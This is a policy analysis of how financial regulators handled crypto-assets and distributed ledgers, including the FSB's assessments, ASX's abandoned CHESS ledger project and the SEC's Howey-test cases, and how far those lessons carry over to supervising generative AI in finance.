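# What financial regulators learned from crypto and distributed ledgers, and how far it applies to AI

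## Crypto, distributed ledgers and their supervisors, 2015–2024

Distributed ledger technology (DLT) lets many computers keep one shared record of transactions, with or without a central operator. Crypto-assets are digital tokens recorded on such a ledger; bitcoin, which dates from 2009, is the oldest and best known. From 2015 to 2024, the public authorities that supervise financial firms and markets, such as central banks and securities commissions, had to deal with both. Banks and stock exchanges were planning to rebuild their back offices on distributed ledgers, while new firms sold tokens to the public, often without a licence. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many of the same authorities turned to generative AI (models that produce text, code, images or other content), often with supervisory tools they had already used on crypto. Whether those tools suit AI depends partly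 on how well they worked on crypto and partly on how similar the two technologies are to supervise.

### How a distributed ledger works

In ordinary finance, each institution keeps its own records. When an investor buys a share, the broker, the custodian bank and the clearing house each update their own database and then check it against the others. A central institution keeps the authoritative record.

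In 2008, Bitcoin's pseudonymous designer, Satoshi Nakamoto, proposed doing without that institution. The Bank for International Settlements' *Distributed ledger technology in payment, clearing and settlement* (2017), a guide for central banks, describes the steps in a transaction. A participant proposes the transaction and signs it with a secret cryptographic key to prove the right to move the asset. Other computers on the network check that the sender has the asset. They gather valid transactions into a block, agree on the block under fixed rules (the "consensus" mechanism) and link it cryptographically to the previous block. Every computer then updates its own copy of the ledger. The result is a blockchain, which is only one form of distributed ledger; others simply update account balances, much as a bank does.

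Anyone can join bitcoin's network, but financial firms mostly preferred closed versions that admitted only approved users. Some kept very little of the original idea. The Australian stock exchange, ASX, for example, chose a design in which only it could write to the ledger, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Assessment of ASX Clearing and Settlement Facilities*.

A retail market grew up around the open ledgers. In a token sale, also called an initial coin offering, developers raise money for planned software by selling tokens that buyers hope to use on it later or resell at a profit. A crypto exchange is a company through which customers buy and sell tokens. According to the US Congressional Research Service's briefing *Cryptocurrency* (2026), most exchanges also trade on their own account and hold their customers' assets. In share trading, different firms usually do these jobs,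 because one firm doing all of them has conflicts of interest. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer aims to keep its value steady against a currency, typically by holding dollars and other safe assets in reserve. The designers of these systems intended them for payments, but trading and speculation became the main use.

The banks wanted instead to reduce the cost of all that checking. DTCC's *Embracing Disruption* (2016), a white paper from the company that processes most US securities trades, said that every bank maintained large, expensive libraries of code solely to reconcile "different versions of the truth". A single shared ledger would, in theory, leave nothing to reconcile. In June 2015 the bank Santander's venture fund, the consultancy Oliver Wyman and the investment firm Anthemis estimated, in a paper carried by the trade site Finextra, that ledgers could cut banks' infrastructure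 costs by $15–20 billion a year by 2022. Two of the three invested in financial start-ups, so they were interested parties.

DTCC had an interest too, since ledgers were supposed to replace central institutions like it, and it proposed itself as coordinator of the change. But it gave specific reasons for its doubts. No distributed ledger was yet running at large scale in finance, and US share trades took three days to settle because of laws and market structure, which a new database would not change.

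### From pilots to boom, collapse and recovery

Banks began experimenting seriously with distributed ledgers in 2015. The World Economic Forum's *How will blockchain technology transform financial services?* (2015) quoted an executive at the Dutch bank ING who had seen suits replace hoodies at blockchain conferences. FinTech Futures reported that by January 2016 Barclays, Credit Suisse and HSBC were among the banks working with R3, a consortium set up to develop ledgers. That month ASX picked a start-up, Digital Asset, to build a prototype replacement for CHESS, the 1990s system that records who owns Australian shares and settles trades in them. ASX committed to the switch in December 2017.

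By then token sales had drawn public attention away from back offices. The 2017 boom raised billions of dollars, much of it for projects that never produced anything, and pushed bitcoin to almost $20,000 that December. A year later the price was below $4,000. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the G20 countries' financial authorities, judged in 2018 that crypto-assets did not yet threaten the financial system. Facebook's 2019 plan to issue its own stablecoin, Libra, alarmed central banks more than the token sales had, because Facebook already had billions of users.

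A second, much larger boom in 2020 and 2021 raised the total value of crypto-assets to about $3 trillion. The market lost roughly $2 trillion of that in 2022. In *The financialisation of Crypto*, Arner, Zetzsche and colleagues (2024) trace the failures from the stablecoin system Terra to the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital, lenders such as Celsius and BlockFi, and, in November, FTX, one of the largest exchanges. They find it ironic that a technology designed to make powerful middlemen unnecessary produced new ones, with the conflicts of interest, hidden risks and runs familiar from older finance.

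ASX halted its ledger project in the month FTX failed, and wrote off A$245–255 million. The Parliament of Australia's *The ASX CHESS Replacement Project* reproduces the main findings of an outside review. The reviewers found that the software was only 63 per cent complete. They also questioned why a system that already had a central operator needed a consensus mechanism, which could reasonably have been asked in 2016.

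Prices recovered in 2024. In January the Securities and Exchange Commission approved the first US exchange-traded funds to hold bitcoin directly, and in December bitcoin passed $100,000. The total value of the crypto market reached $4 trillion in October 2025 but had fallen back to around $2.5 trillion by March 2026.

### Who supervises what

Each supervisor has a perimeter, the legal boundary of the firms and activities it may regulate. In the United States, several agencies divide financial supervision among themselves, and which of them oversees a firm depends more on the firm's licence than on what it does. *Who Regulates Whom?* (Labonte, 2023) and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025) describe these agencies. At the end of 2024, their authority over crypto was roughly as follows.

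| Authority | Main territory | Hold on crypto |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Companies that sell securities to the public; stock exchanges, brokers, funds and investment advisers | Tokens that count as securities, and firms that deal in them |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Futures and other derivatives markets | Crypto futures; in direct purchases of tokens that are commodities, only fraud and manipulation |
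| Federal Reserve | Bank holding companies; state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System | What those banks do with crypto |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | National banks | What those banks do with crypto |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Other state-chartered banks; deposit insurance; winding up failed banks | What those banks do with crypto |
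| The states | State-chartered banks, insurers, money transmitters | Registration of crypto firms, in most states |

The gap is in the second row, where no federal market regulator licensed exchanges that sold tokens for cash if the tokens were not securities. Whether a token was a security therefore mattered a great deal, and the SEC and the industry fought over that in court for years. Crypto firms also had to register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, but only for anti-money-laundering controls.

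In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises markets and how firms treat their customers. From 2020 crypto firms had to register with the Financial Conduct Authority under anti-money-laundering rules, and in 2023 Parliament laid the basis for a fuller regime. In the European Union, national authorities supervise most firms, two EU agencies (one for securities markets, one for banking) coordinate them, and the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. The EU went furthest in writing new law. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), in force since June 2023 and fully applicable since the end of 2024, requires crypto firms to hold a licence and token issuers to make disclosures, prohibits insider trading, and sets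 separate requirements for stablecoins.

These maps reflect two philosophies of supervision. Securities supervision relies on disclosure. A company that wants to sell shares must publish its accounts, plans and risks, but investors may still lose their money on a bad business that was honestly described. Labonte stresses that registration with the SEC does not certify an investment as good or safe, and that the SEC generally cannot stop market participants from taking risks. Bank supervision aims to keep banks solvent, because governments insure deposits and one bank's failure can spread to others. Examiners go into the bank, read documents that the public never sees, and can order it to drop a line of business. Banks comply because the supervisor can withdraw their charter or deposit insurance.

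The two kinds of agency therefore had different powers over crypto. A bank supervisor could privately tell a bank to stay away from tokens without settling their legal status, but the SEC had to establish that a token fell under its statute, usually after the token had been sold. Labonte observes that nothing stops a new product from reaching the market until an agency brings a case, and cases take years and staff. The CFTC, which many in the industry preferred as their regulator, had about 561 employees in September 2025, compared with more than 4,000 at the SEC.

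### How generative AI differs

For most of crypto's history, banks had little to do with it. The risky activity took place in new firms at or beyond the edge of the regulatory perimeter, and supervisors spent much of their effort keeping banks and crypto apart. By contrast, banks, brokers and insurers have used generative AI themselves almost from the start, so supervisors can hardly keep banks away from it. Grennan (2026), in *FinTech Regulation in the United States*, lists automated investment advice, equity research, risk assessment and credit scoring among the established uses of AI in finance, with large language models now entering portfolio management.

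Bank supervisors are in a stronger position with AI than they were with crypto. A bank that lets a model draft loan decisions remains answerable for them, and its examiners may ask how it tested the model. Labonte notes that bank regulators could restrict banks' use of crypto even where they had no authority over crypto itself. That power reached only a small part of crypto activity, but it covers most of the AI use that concerns a financial supervisor.

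The companies that make the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are mostly not financial firms, and they need no financial licence to train or sell a model. Supervisors have some powers over companies that supply banks, but these cover the service to the bank, not the design of a general-purpose product with hundreds of millions of other users. A crypto exchange could in principle come under financial supervision by obtaining a licence, because trading assets for customers is a financial activity, whereas training a language model is not.

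AI models also differ from crypto in that the public does not buy them as assets in the hope of a gain. Securities supervisors encountered crypto as a stream of products for sale, but they encounter AI chiefly through what companies and advisers tell investors about their use of it, and through its use in trading and advice.

Grennan sees more continuity between crypto and AI. She argues that in both fields technology companies have replaced banks as the source of innovation, and old problems such as conflicts of interest and unequal information have returned in new forms. She also finds that start-ups combining the two are growing especially fast. Some, for example, let AI agents (models that take actions as well as produce text) make transactions on a blockchain. Arner and colleagues likewise conclude from the crypto failures that activities with the same function and the same risk should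 face the same rules. This principle is easy to apply to an AI system that gives investment advice, because advice is a financial function with its own rules. It is much harder to apply to the company that trained the underlying model, because the model performs no financial function until someone uses it for one.

### Four questions for judging what transfers

A habit that served supervisors well with crypto may fail with AI because the circumstances that made it work are missing, and the reverse can happen too. Four questions bring those circumstances out:

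1. Is the party causing the harm within the supervisor's reach?
2. Does the harm grow with the size of a market?
3. Can it be undone?
4. Can the supervisor see it coming?

Supervisors could often act against more of the crypto market than talk of decentralisation suggested. Even if a token has no issuer, the people who sell it or store it for customers may need a licence, and a supervisor can act against them. Firms based abroad were harder to reach. When a bank's AI system misleads a customer, the supervisor can act against the bank. If the fault lies in the model, the supervisor can tell the bank to stop using it but usually cannot order the developer to fix it. A fraudster who uses a public model to imitate a customer's voice has no licence to revoke.

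Market size mattered in crypto because losses fell mainly on people who had put money in. While the sums were small and banks stayed out, a supervisor could monitor the total and postpone a decision, which is a reasonable way to treat a speculative asset. This approach fits AI less well, because a lender that runs every application through one faulty model can harm thousands of people even if no market has formed. The amount that firms spend on AI, or the share price of the companies that make it, would give little idea of the damage.

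DTCC warned in 2016 that distributed ledgers offered no way to cancel or reverse an entry, although banks correct mistaken payments every day. Most of the harm from crypto was nonetheless lost money, which courts and liquidators can partly make good. In Australia, ASX could abandon its new system and go on settling trades because it had kept the old one, CHESS, running. A bank can likewise abandon an AI tool if it has kept the staff and procedures that the tool replaced. It can also reconsider a loan that it wrongly refused, but it cannot undo a leak of customer data by a model.

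The Australian case also shows that close supervision may not reveal that a project is about to fail. Regulators attended workshops on the project from 2015, the central bank assessed ASX's facilities every year, and the accountants EY reviewed the project's governance and progress. In February 2022 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission told a parliamentary committee, "The technology has actually been built", and EY found the assurance programme fit for purpose, subject to three recommendations. ASX halted the project nine months later. ASX was a single licensed company with a well-defined task, and both its supervisors regarded the project as important. Crypto markets at least published their prices by the minute, and open ledgers showed every transfer, though not what an exchange such as FTX was doing with its customers' money in its own accounts. When a bank uses a generative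 model, examiners can read the bank's tests and error records, but the developer keeps the training data and most of its own test results. Even the developer cannot list in advance everything the model will do.

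## Judging how much a new technology matters

Supervisors have limited staff, and many heavily promoted technologies turn out not to matter much. Before deciding what to do about a new one, a supervisor has to decide how much attention it deserves. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) judged this for crypto mainly by the size of the market.

### Measuring crypto by its size

In March 2018, three months after bitcoin's first big peak, the FSB's chair, Mark Carney, told the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors in a letter that crypto-assets posed no risk to global financial stability "at this time". *Financial Stability Board issues letter to G20 Finance Ministers* (2018), a summary by the law firm Orrick, gives his two reasons: the market was small, and people made little use of crypto in the real economy or in financial transactions. Carney noted that even at their recent peak,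 crypto-assets had been worth less than 1 per cent of world output (quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin and crypto assets may one day threaten financial system, says report*). He added that wider use and closer links with the rest of finance could change the assessment.

At the peak in January 2018, all crypto-assets together were worth roughly $800 billion, equivalent to 0.9 per cent of that year's world output of about $86 trillion. At the next peak, in November 2021, they were worth about $3 trillion, equivalent to 3.1 per cent of world output of about $97 trillion. The ratio had more than tripled in under four years.

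The ratio roughly indicates how much poorer the holders would be if prices collapsed, and so how far they might cut their spending. The FSB's *Crypto-assets report to the G20* (2018) gave this "wealth effect" as the reason for tracking the market's size. The figure is crude even for this purpose, because market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. That number includes tokens whose owners have lost the keys, and the holders could never all have sold at that price.

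The ratio does not show how much crypto was bought with borrowed money. Suppose a fund buys $100 of bitcoin with $10 of its own money and $90 from a bank. If the price falls by 75 per cent, as it did in 2022, the bitcoin is worth $25, and the bank is $65 short unless it sold in time. If the fund had used only its own money, the market value of crypto would be the same, but no lender would have lost anything.

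In October 2018, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2018) listed leverage (investing with borrowed money) and low liquidity among the main risks of crypto-assets. Its July report had called financial institutions' exposures an important measure, but said that figures on them would enter the monitoring framework only "to the extent that they become available". The FSB could track the size of the market from public prices, but it did not yet have the figures needed to tell whether a crash could spread.

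The 2022 crypto crash tested the FSB's conclusion. In *Crypto shocks and retail losses*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2023) compared countries in the week after the stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed and again after the exchange FTX failed. They found at best a weak relationship between how widely people used crypto and how much share prices and financial conditions worsened. So the FSB's conclusion held even after the market had more than tripled relative to world output. The main reason was probably that banks held little crypto, partly because their supervisors discouraged it, rather than that the market was small. Cornelli and colleagues warn that the same crash could have done much more damage had crypto been more closely tied to the rest of finance.

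### What retail users lost

The FSB was concerned with financial stability, but many supervisors also have to protect customers. For them, the ratio of crypto's size to world output was close to useless, because even a relatively tiny market could cost millions of people their savings.

Cornelli and colleagues had no customer account data, so they estimated losses from daily data on downloads and use of more than 200 crypto exchange apps in 95 countries, from August 2015 to mid-December 2022. They treated each download as a new investor. Almost three-quarters of users had downloaded an app when bitcoin cost more than $20,000. If those users bought bitcoin the same day and kept it, they were losing money by the end of 2022, when the price was below $20,000. The economists also simulated investors who bought $100 of bitcoin in the month of the download and every month afterwards. The median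 investor would have put in $900 and lost $431. On this assumption, 81 per cent of users lost money, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Study shows vast majority of retail Bitcoin investors lost money* (2022), which reported on an earlier version of the research.

These estimates of what users probably lost depend on assumptions about how users behaved. Some people downloaded an app and never bought, some sold early, and many bought tokens other than bitcoin. In the earlier version, Auer and Cornelli called the three-quarters figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The estimates also depend on the end date. The market was near its low in December 2022, and a user who held until bitcoin passed $100,000 two years later would have made a profit.

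Two other findings depend less on the end date. New users tended to arrive about two months after a rise in price, which suggests that the rise drew them in. In the days after both collapses in 2022, addresses holding more than 1,000 bitcoin reduced their holdings while the smallest holders bought. This pattern fits large investors selling to small ones as the market fell, although a large address may not belong to a single investor, because an exchange can keep many customers' coins at one address.

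### The Australian stock exchange's ledger

ASX made the opposite mistake of expecting too much of distributed ledgers, which cost both its shareholders and its customers money. ASX wrote off about A$250 million, and witnesses told the Parliament of Australia that other firms had also spent heavily on preparing for the new settlement system. Computershare, which keeps share registers for companies, had assigned more than 60 people to the work for over five years and spent A$15–20 million. The stockbrokers' association asked its members for their costs, and the one-third that replied had spent A$69 million in total.

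The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which supervises ASX jointly with the Reserve Bank of Australia, used the word "hubris" when it told the same inquiry that ASX's leaders had chosen the technology themselves, apparently without much consultation. ASX replied that it had spent two years testing whether a ledger could meet the required standard before starting the project in earnest.

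The ledger was slow at high volume. In ASX's design, the software sent each transaction to the ledger and waited for the result, which caused delay. Two transactions that changed the same client's holding of the same share would interfere with each other if they went through at the same time. The developers therefore grouped transactions into batches, but the ledger software limited the size of each batch. Accenture, the consultancy that reviewed the project, thought these problems need not matter for simple transactions, but they did matter for the large, complex runs that settle a stock market's trades.

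ASX also raised the capacity it wanted after Australian trading peaked at about 7.2 million trades in a day in March 2020, as the pandemic hit markets. Its supplier, Digital Asset, said the requirement had gone from 2 million trades a day to around 15 million. ASX replied that the 2 million had applied only to the prototype and that it had always wanted 10 million at launch.

The supervisors saw early that capacity could be a problem. In 2017 ASIC published questions for firms considering a distributed ledger, including "how scalable is your proposal?" In October 2020 ASIC and the Reserve Bank told ASX to increase capacity substantially and to support independent assurance before switching over. But the outside reviews that followed mostly covered ASX's management of the project. ASX didn't commission Accenture's review, which examined the software itself, until August 2022, and the project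 stopped within months. Finextra's *ASX takes A$250m hit after scrapping DLT-based Chess replacement project* quotes ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, as calling it "altogether unsatisfactory" that such findings could emerge so late.

ASIC had also been too optimistic. On 10 February 2022 ASX told investors that the project was "progressing well". The next day ASIC assured Parliament that the technology had been built. ASX has since admitted that the project was off the critical path to its launch date by 21 December 2021, according to ASIC's *ASX admits misleading conduct relating to CHESS replacement project* (2026). Le May reports in *Federal Court approves $20.5 million penalty for ASX Ltd over misleading statement* that the project had carried a "red" rating inside the company for months. ASIC described itself as in "continuous engagement" with ASX, but either it did not know about that rating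 or the rating did not change what it told Parliament.

More reports might not have helped. Whitfield, Holman and Debelle (2026), in *Inquiry into ASX Group*, counted over 120 reports since January 2020 on ASX's governance, capability, culture and risk management, some required by the regulators. The panel concluded that these reviews had overwhelmed the company without dealing with its underlying problems. ASX staff told the panel they doubted the regulators' capability. ASX had reasons to shift the blame, but a parliamentary committee had already urged ASIC, the Reserve Bank and the Treasury in 2024 to improve their most senior people's understanding of technology. ASX is now replacing CHESS with an existing product from Tata Consultancy Services. The first part went live on 20 April 2026, according to ASIC's *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026). In 2023,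 ASX expected settlement to follow in 2028 or 2029.

### Counting the use of AI

AI used inside firms has no market price to track, so supervisors mostly ask firms whether they use it. In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed firms about this since 2019. The share of firms using AI rose from 58 per cent in 2022 to 75 per cent in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). It had reached 86 per cent in the latest survey, published in October 2026 (Jakubowski, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, 2026).

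The latest rise is less certain than it looks because both surveys were small. The 2024 survey had 118 respondents, according to Tech Monitor. Only about 100 firms completed the 2026 survey. Even with random samples of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about ten percentage points, almost as large as the rise itself. The samples were not random, and the firms reported on themselves, which adds further uncertainty.

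A more basic difficulty is that "using AI" covers both a tool that tidies up emails and a model that decides who gets a loan. The adoption rate resembles crypto's market value in this respect, as an easy figure to collect that gives little idea of possible harm. The survey's more detailed answers are more useful. A Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), gives several of them:

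- 80 per cent of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2 per cent gave them a high degree of autonomy.
- Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered most important.
- Only 24 per cent of firms said they understood those outside systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances.
- Three suppliers accounted for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported.

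The low autonomy is reassuring for now. The third item is the most worrying, because a bank that relies on its supplier's description of a system cannot tell its supervisor much about how that system might fail. The survey is also slow. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) reports that the Bank published the previous edition in November 2024 and that firms had until 31 July 2026 to answer the new one. For almost two years, while agents were spreading, the latest figures were from 2024.

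Other countries' authorities are mostly no further ahead. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) drew on a survey of FSB members, which received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. It concluded that monitoring was "at an early stage". A large majority of respondents collected data on AI adoption, usually through voluntary, irregular surveys of firms. They did not agree on what counts as AI.

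Financial authorities knew much less about what could go wrong. Many collected reports of cyber incidents, for example, but often could not tell which ones involved AI. Only a few gathered any information on correlated behaviour, the danger that many firms using similar models and data will sell at the same moment. The FSB proposed indicators to fill these gaps, including measures of how critical an AI supplier is to a firm's work and how easily the firm could replace it.

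This looks like 2018, when there was also plenty of information on size but little on exposure. It is only a resemblance, however, because the FSB did not work on crypto first and then turn to AI. According to a presentation by Oezcan (2025), a member of the FSB's secretariat, the FSB published its first report on AI in finance in November 2017, four months before Carney's letter.

The investment boom is the one AI risk for which size is a sensible place to start. If lenders and investors put enormous sums into data centres and AI companies, a fall in value can hurt them much as it would with any other asset. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that this makes stress more likely to spread from one part of finance to another. To judge that risk, the Bank needs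 to know who has lent to whom, as well as the total. The same report says that more capable agents and freely downloadable models are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat. Spending figures are a poor guide to that threat, because a criminal can misuse a cheap model.

### Supervisors' own skills

Better data would help only if supervisors could interpret them. In a survey of 148 financial supervisors conducted with the Cambridge SupTech Lab, which studies supervisors' use of technology, 54 per cent said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI tools and models. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues drew on the survey in 2026, writing for the rating company S&P Global with the consultancy Digital Transformation Solutions.

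About 30 per cent of financial firms said they had fully deployed generative AI, but only 2 per cent of supervisors had it in sustained use. Another 32 per cent of supervisors were running pilots or limited deployments, and 36 per cent said generative AI did not yet apply to their work.

The gap in AI use between supervisors and firms matters less than it seems. A supervisor can check a bank's tests of a credit model without running a chatbot, and the authors accept that supervisors do not need to match the firms they oversee. Digital Transformation Solutions also has an interest here, since it runs a platform that catalogues technology for supervisors. Still, using AI tools probably teaches staff something about how the tools fail, and it can save time. One unnamed central bank used an AI agent that suggests next steps to its analysts, and cut a review of risks at the firms it supervises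 from a week to less than a day.

The 54 per cent is harder to dismiss, because supervisors have little reason to exaggerate their own weakness. The worldwide figure includes authorities in poorer countries, so it may overstate the weakness of the largest ones. But Australia is a rich country with experienced regulators, and they still failed to spot in time that one company's software could not do its job.

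### Waiting for data or acting early

Regulators had good reason to wait in 2018. Nobody knew which crypto products would last, and the FSB turned out to be right about stability. But the delay harmed customers, and some of that harm was avoidable. The data behind the BIS study go back to 2015, and although economists assembled them only in 2022, a supervisor who had them in early 2018 could have seen new users arriving soon after each price rise. That would have been reason enough to warn them, whatever crypto's size relative to world output.

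Regulators have waited too long when the most important measure is still on their list of data to collect while the number of people or firms affected keeps growing. This had happened with crypto by 2021. AI in finance shows some of the same signs. Firms have adopted AI agents quickly, few understand their suppliers' systems in depth, and few authorities have data on whether those systems would lead firms to make the same trades.

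A supervisor that moves early risks writing rules for a technology that never arrives, or lending a project credibility it has not earned. ASX's project showed warning signs. The company kept changing the launch date while official assessments stayed favourable, and it left the hardest requirement, capacity, until late.

Regulators can act early without writing a new rule. ASIC and the Reserve Bank could have insisted on a full-scale test of trading volumes before ASX committed itself in December 2017, and a failure then would have cost a small part of the eventual A$250 million. For AI, regulators could similarly require the largest banks to report every quarter which important functions depend on which model, and how long each function could continue without it. A short list like this would be much less of a burden than ASX's 120 reports, and supervisors could drop it if AI mattered less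 than expected, though they would still need staff able to recognise a bad answer.

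## Deciding whether existing rules apply

After deciding that a technology deserves attention, a supervisor has to work out which rules cover it. It can apply existing law, even if the people who wrote that law never imagined the technology. It can write new rules, or ask the legislature to. Or it can wait until it knows more about how people use the technology. With crypto, the SEC, New York State and the European Union all waited for some years. The SEC then mainly applied old law, while New York State and the European Union wrote new rules.

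Many financial authorities call themselves technology-neutral, meaning that their rules depend on an activity and its risks, whatever technology a firm uses. This principle favours applying existing law to new products. For example, if a company must publish its accounts before it sells shares to the public, it should not escape that duty by recording the shares on a blockchain. But the principle doesn't determine what kind of activity a new product involves, which is what the SEC and the crypto industry disagreed about.

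### The Howey test on a token sale

American securities law covers shares, bonds and "investment contracts", a term that Congress did not define. The Supreme Court defined it in 1946 in a case against the W.J. Howey Company, which sold strips of Florida orange grove together with a contract to tend the trees and sell the fruit. Many of the buyers were out-of-state guests at the company's hotel who had no plans to farm. The Court held that the buyers were investing in Howey's business, although on paper they were buying land.

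In July 2017 the SEC applied the Howey test to The DAO, a kind of investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain. People at a German start-up, Slock.it, had created it, and in the spring of 2016 it sold tokens for ether, Ethereum's own coin, then worth about $150 million. Token holders were to vote on which projects to fund and to share in the earnings. Before they had funded any, an attacker exploited a flaw in the software and diverted about a third of the ether. The SEC's report went through the four parts of the test:

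1. **An investment of money.** Buyers paid in ether and not in dollars. The SEC counted this, because courts accept anything of value as "money".
2. **A common enterprise.** The DAO pooled the ether to pay for projects, so its holders would gain or lose together.
3. **A reasonable expectation of profit.** The promoters had told buyers that they would share in what the projects earned.
4. **Profit from the efforts of others.** This part took the most argument, because token holders had votes. But they could vote only on proposals that "curators" chosen by the promoters had approved. The holders were also numerous, scattered and mostly pseudonymous, so they could hardly organise to run the fund themselves.

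The SEC concluded that the tokens were securities. The promoters should therefore have registered the sale or qualified for an exemption, and platforms that traded the tokens should have considered whether they had to register as exchanges. The agency charged nobody and published its findings as a warning. The SEC (2017) said in its announcement that whether another token was a security would depend on the facts, "regardless of the terminology or technology used".

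The test works well on a sale like this one, in which buyers give money to a team that promises to build something, but less well once a token is in daily use and no particular person or group runs the network. In June 2018 William Hinman, a senior SEC official, said in a speech that a digital asset "all by itself is not a security", and that bitcoin and ether did not appear to be securities because their networks were decentralised. SEC staff published a longer list of factors in 2019. Hinman's view implied that a token could start out as part of a securities offering and later stop being part of one, but no one was responsible for announcing when that had happened.

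### One token, two answers

The case against Ripple Labs showed how much the application of existing rules could depend on how a company sold its token. The SEC sued Ripple in December 2020 over its sales of XRP, a token that Ripple had promoted for use in international payments. In July 2023, Judge Analisa Torres of the federal court in Manhattan divided Ripple's distributions into three groups. HackerNoon's *SEC v. Ripple* reprints part of the order, including her reasoning on exchange sales, and *SEC v. Ripple Labs*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the rest of the outcome.

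| How Ripple distributed XRP | Securities transaction? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to institutions under written contracts | Yes | Buyers knew they were paying Ripple, and expected it to use the money in ways that would raise the price |
| Sales to the public on exchanges | No | Buyers could not know whether they were paying Ripple or some other holder of XRP |
| Transfers to employees, developers and others, which Ripple valued at $609 million | No | Recipients did not pay Ripple money for the tokens |

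The result is odd for a law meant to protect investors. Institutions with their own lawyers got the benefit of securities law, while members of the public who bought the same token on an exchange did not. Torres's answer follows from the test if buyers must expect profits from the company's use of their own money. Her colleague Jed Rakoff rejected that reading eighteen days later, in the SEC's case against Terraform Labs, the company behind the failed stablecoin TerraUSD. He declined to distinguish between tokens according to how the company had sold them, because a promoter's public promises could lead someone buying on an exchange to expect profits just as they could a direct buyer.

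Neither ruling bound other judges, because a district court's opinion is not binding precedent even within its own district, as JD Supra's *SEC v. Ripple Labs* notes. In August 2024 Torres ordered Ripple to pay about $125 million. Juarez's *SDNY Issues Final Ruling on SEC v. Ripple* reports that the SEC had sought about $876 million, but that the judge found it had not shown that Ripple's sales harmed any investor. Both sides dropped their appeals in August 2025, before a higher court could choose between the two readings.

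### Cases in place of rules

The SEC brought its first crypto case in July 2013 and had brought 207 by the end of 2024, according to *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement*, the consultancy Cornerstone Research's count of the agency's court cases and administrative proceedings. It brought 30 in 2022, 47 in 2023 and 33 in 2024, which leaves 97 for 2013 to 2021. The 2022 figure is from an earlier edition, as reported in Blockworks' *Gensler's SEC brought 46 crypto-related enforcements in 2023* (2024).

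| | Jay Clayton (May 2017 – December 2020) | Gary Gensler (April 2021 – December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto cases brought | 70 | 125 |
| Share alleging fraud | 54% | 66% |
| Share alleging an unregistered securities offering | 71% | 63% |
| Share that commissioners approved unanimously | 50% | 37% |
| Monetary penalties | $1.52 billion | $6.05 billion |

Penalties under Gensler totaled four times those under Clayton because of a single $4.55 billion settlement with Terraform, which was already bankrupt. Without that settlement, the two totals are almost the same.

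The fraud figures matter more for the argument about "regulation by enforcement", the complaint that the SEC made policy by suing companies instead of writing rules. Lying to investors was already clearly illegal, so the complaint applies mainly to cases with no allegation of fraud. There were 32 of these under Clayton and 42 under Gensler, though their share of all crypto cases fell. But the defendants changed. Clayton's SEC mostly pursued companies that had issued tokens, whereas Gensler's also sued lending platforms and exchanges, which had built their businesses on the assumption that most of the tokens they handled were not securities.

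Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, became the main test. In July 2022 it petitioned the SEC to write rules on when a token is a security and how a company that trades tokens could comply. In June 2023, before answering the petition, the SEC sued Coinbase for operating as an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency. That December the SEC rejected the petition in a single paragraph, and Coinbase appealed.

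Coinbase's petition described practical obstacles to applying existing securities rules to tokens. A registered exchange may list only registered securities, so it would have to drop tokens that are not securities. Brokers must keep "physical possession or control" of customers' securities, which is hard to apply to something that exists only as a ledger entry. Disclosure rules require a company's accounts and the names of its directors, but some tokens have no company behind them.

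On 13 January 2025, in *Coinbase, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Ambro (2025) wrote for the appeals court and rejected all of Coinbase's arguments that the SEC had to write rules. An agency may develop policy case by case, and the law often stops people from doing business in the way they would like. But the SEC did have to explain its refusal, and it had not done so properly. It said it disagreed that the existing rules were unworkable but did not say why, which the court called "vacuous". It also said it had other priorities, but only pointed to everything else on its agenda. The court described its third reason, that it might learn from work already in progress, as "many words that mean very little". Any of the three reasons would have been enough if the SEC had explained it properly.

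The court sent the decision back to the agency but would not order it to make rules. American judges have ordered rulemaking only in extreme cases. Ambro's example was a workplace safety agency that had failed for almost ten years to limit workers' exposure to a cancer-causing chemical. Coinbase's interests, by contrast, were mainly economic. So a financial regulator in the United States can lawfully wait a long time before making rules if it gives a proper reason.

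The SEC never had to supply one. Within weeks it had new leaders and a Crypto Task Force meant to "draw clear regulatory lines", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *3rd Circuit Rules for Coinbase* (2025) reports. It then dropped its case against Coinbase. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* (2026) records that the agency closed a series of prominent crypto matters for policy reasons or dismissed them with prejudice, which bars it from bringing the same claims again. The SEC said the dismissals would help it reform its approach and did not rest on "any assessment of the merits", according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Mid-Year Update* (2025).

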